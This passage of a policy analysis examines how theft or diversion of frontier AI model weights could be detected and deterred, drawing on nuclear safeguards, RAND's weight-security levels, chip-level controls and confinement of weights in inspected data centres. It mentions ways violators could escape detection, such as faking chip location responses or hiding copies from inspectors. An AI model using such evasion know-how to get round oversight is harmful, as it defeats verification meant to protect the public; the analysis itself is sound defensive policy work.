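| Finished model, chips still to be acquired | 7 to 210 days | 6 to 209 days | None to 203 days | None to 180 days |
| Unfinished model, further training needed | 30 to 180 days | 29 to 179 days | 23 to 173 days | None to 150 days |

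Cautious inspectors would plan for the shortest conversion time in each range, as Cochran wants the IAEA to do. When the chips are ready, no detection deadline makes sense, because a government that already runs the model can use it for a forbidden purpose within hours. The 28-day deadline applies only if the holder has to remove the model's refusals and works no faster than Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1.

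When the holder of a stolen model still needs chips, the time available to detect the theft before the model is used depends on whether the holder can rent them. If cloud companies check their customers poorly, it may have a working system in a week. Good checks would force it to buy and install hardware, which probably takes at least a month, so inspectors who could respond within a week would have about three weeks to notice the theft. A deadline for finding the copy is therefore useful only if someone else controls access to chips.

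A deadline of a few weeks makes most sense when the model needs further training. But even that deadline would be hard to meet, judging by past cases. Anthropic may have taken up to 49 days to notice the Alibaba campaign, and Google took at least 587 days to find Ding's first uploads.

Some uses take time after the model is running. A group making a biological weapon may still have months of laboratory work ahead, and the police might find the group in that time. An AI inspectorate could add those months to the conversion time, but it would then be relying on the holder having no laboratory ready.

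Where the benefit builds up gradually, as it does in AI research, a late response can still deny the holder part of it. Suppose the taken model has a 120-day lead and the holder can use it immediately. If detection takes 49 days and the response another 30, the holder gets 79 days of use and loses the remaining 41, about a third of the lead. If detection takes 587 days, the whole lead has run out before the response begins (own arithmetic).

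Daley (2026) applies the same reasoning to forbidden training runs in *Proving the Negative*. He writes that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

### What a steady risk of detection deters

Deterrence does not require the inequality to hold. Suppose a violator faces a 10 percent chance of detection each month, and each month's chance is independent of the others. The chance that inspectors have detected the violation after n months is

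1 − 0.9^n

The last column of the next table shows how many months of use the violator gets on average if detection comes at the end of a month and stops the use immediately (own arithmetic).

| Planned use | Chance of detection | Expected use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 34 percent | 3.4 months |
| 12 months | 72 percent | 7.2 months |
| 24 months | 92 percent | 9.2 months |

A violator that needs a lead for only four months can expect to get 86 percent of the use it planned. One that needs a two-year programme can expect to get 38 percent, and will probably be caught. The same inspections therefore seriously hinder a lasting secret programme but do little to prevent a brief advantage.

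Penalties can make up for some of the difference. If the violator keeps its gain, the penalty has to be about 2.9 times that gain to deter four months of use, but only about 1.1 times to deter two years. Alternatively, inspectors could try to detect more violations, but they would need a 44 percent chance of detecting a violation each month to have a 90 percent chance of catching it within four months (own arithmetic).

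The assumption of independence may make the long-term figure too high. Suppose half of all violators hide so well that inspectors never find them, and the rest face a 20 percent chance of detection each month. The average chance in the first month is still 10 percent. After four months it is 30 percent, close to the original figure, but after two years it is only 50 percent instead of 92 (own arithmetic). Real inspectors would not know whether violators differed in this way or were all equally easy to find. A file on a drive in a safe is in the half that inspectors never find, and a programme with hundreds of staff is probably in the other half.

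However, a violator can still be caught after it has stopped, as happened with Ding's first uploads. If the monthly chance of detection stays at 10 percent after four months of use, the violator faces a 92 percent chance of exposure within two years of the start. Late exposure can't take away the lead, but it can bring a penalty. The threat of a penalty deters only if the violator would still be vulnerable to it, so it deters least when the taken model offers a decisive advantage.

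### What detection still allows after a copy has left

**Attribution.** A watermark, payment records or server logs may show who took a model, but convincing the accused or its friends is harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) describes how the United States raised its suspicions of a treaty violation in several meetings with Russia from 2013, gave Russia evidence, and in 2018 published the Russian designation of the suspect missile, 9M729. Russia denied the violation throughout and, according to press reports, began to deploy the missile.

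**Penalties.** Max Kampelman, one of Reagan's negotiators, told senators in 1988 that the United States should meet any Soviet cheating with a commensurate response (Los Angeles Times, *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*). Governments find this hard to do quickly if they have to choose the response after the violation. Daley would have the parties to an AI agreement decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. These could start with closer inspections or the loss of market access. Agreeing in advance would shorten the response time, the one term in the inequality that does not depend on technology.

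Other states could stop selling chips to the violator. This would limit how many instances of the model it could add but would not affect the chips it already had, so it would help mainly against plans that need thousands of instances.

If a model with strong hacking skills is stolen, the developer still has the original. It can use the original to look for the software flaws that the holder of the copy is likely to find, and tell software makers to fix them. This reduces the benefit of the theft even if nobody finds the copy. There is no equally fast way to repair the biological weaknesses that a stolen model could help someone exploit.

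If one side breaks an agreement, the other may stop observing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States considered new missiles of its own to give Russia an incentive to comply with the INF Treaty. Several analysts warned that leaving arms control agreements could backfire by removing all constraints on Russia's nuclear forces. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, about six years after it first raised the issue of Russia's compliance.

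The Foreign Service Journal (2020) notes that on-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty's terms provided, and considers this one reason the treaty was open to violation.

For AI, release would mean that the injured party could resume training. The threat of this deters only if that party has kept a large stock of chips, because 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for a 10^26 FLOP training run that 100,000 could complete in a month. But keeping that stock also makes it easier for the party to break its own promise not to train.

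### Noticing preparations and slowing conversion

If inspectors can't act between the taking and the use, they can try to look for evidence earlier. Nitze counted on seeing missile tests and troop training. Daley thinks a large training run is a suitable target because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. A thief may also prepare visibly, by renting servers or looking for an employee to bribe. But a government with a model already running on its own chips may have nothing to prepare, so early warning may fail when the conversion time is shortest.

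Controls on hardware could lengthen that conversion time. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared. The processor could also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and an enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024 they thought developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If all the chips in a country had these controls, a government that wanted to run an undeclared model would have to find chips without them. That would move it from the first row of the table to the second and raise the shortest conversion time from hours to about a week.

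Scher and Thiergart also suggest estimating a chip's location by timing its responses to signals from servers around the world. A state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses. Both ideas work only if they cover nearly every chip, because sixteen old chips are enough for small-scale use.

### Limiting who may hold the item

Cochran's remedy is to bar states without nuclear weapons from holding a significant quantity of plutonium or high enriched uranium, either as metal or in compounds. He would also bar them from having enrichment or reprocessing plants and from doing research on reprocessing, because that research trains people in plutonium chemistry. This would solve the timing problem by leaving those states with nothing to convert quickly. It would also deepen the treaty's division between states that may have such materials and plants and states that may not.

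The IAEA's founding statute has a milder version, under which the Agency can require states to deposit with it any material they produce beyond what they need for approved uses, so that they can't stockpile it.

The closest proposal for AI is Scher and Thiergart's, which would keep a model's weights inside a closely watched data centre. An agreement that applied this to every covered model would confine the weights to a few verified sites. It would restrict where weights are held rather than which states may hold them, so it need not divide countries into two classes unless only some were allowed to host a site.

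Confinement works well against theft if the security is good enough. It is less reliable against diversion, because the host government controls the land the building stands on. Inspectors inside could see misuse as it happened, cutting detection time to minutes, but they would also need a way to stop it. For instance, the host and the inspectorate could each hold part of the key that decrypts the weights, and the inspectorate could withhold its part when the chips next restarted. The host might still seize the site while the model was running.

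### RAND's security levels

How secure such a site could be is partly a technical question. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew on interviews with more than 30 experts to define five security levels for model weights. Each level is defined by the attackers that a system at that level should probably be able to stop. The table lists some measures RAND associates with each level.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
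| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a central system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
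| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts broadly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the highest two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, and about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most.

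The levels mainly concern foreign governments that steal in secret. RAND warns that companies will have a much harder time if their own country's intelligence services use state power against them, so even SL5 is not a defence against diversion by the host country.

Since then, Thiergart and colleagues have turned SL5 into a first draft of a standard. Their task force, founded in March 2025, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a company that waits until it discovers a dangerous ability could still be securing the model when others release an equally capable one. To avoid this, it would have to prepare the site before it finished training.

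Companies are still a long way from that goal. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly SL3. It also says that in April 2026 unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day of the model's limited release, and used it. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but confinement would have to prevent both.

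The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* concludes that AI agents can now carry out complex cyber operations on their own. If these agents let criminals do what only states could do in 2024, the measures RAND listed for SL3 may no longer stop those criminals. But defenders have the same tools, so the net effect is uncertain.

### The price of confinement

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. He says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. He doubts that companies will pay for such a facility by themselves, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less on security. He suggests starting with small sites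 that run models but do not train them. These sites could also take in a model whose dangers became apparent only after training.

Under the draft standard, staff would need deep background checks, and some would face restrictions after leaving their jobs. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. Each set of weights would have to stay in a single building, and large transfers to another site would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Offering a model to the public at SL5 is harder still, and RAND called for more research on how to do it. Confinement therefore suits models that a company uses mainly for its own research.

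An international agreement adds a conflict between security and inspection. SL5 keeps out everyone without a reason to be there, while an agreement would require admitting inspectors whom a rival government may have chosen. Daley expects this to be the central difficulty. Records that show whether a state is complying may also reveal how quickly it can assemble chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. If the state restricts the records, the other side becomes less certain that it is complying and demands more access. Daley would have the parties test in advance exactly what each monitoring device reveals besides whether a state is complying, though he doubts that anyone can eliminate the leakage.

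Daley's precedent is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty and spying a government would tolerate, not the science of detecting explosions. The two sides never settled the difference, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, for which they would have needed the inspections.
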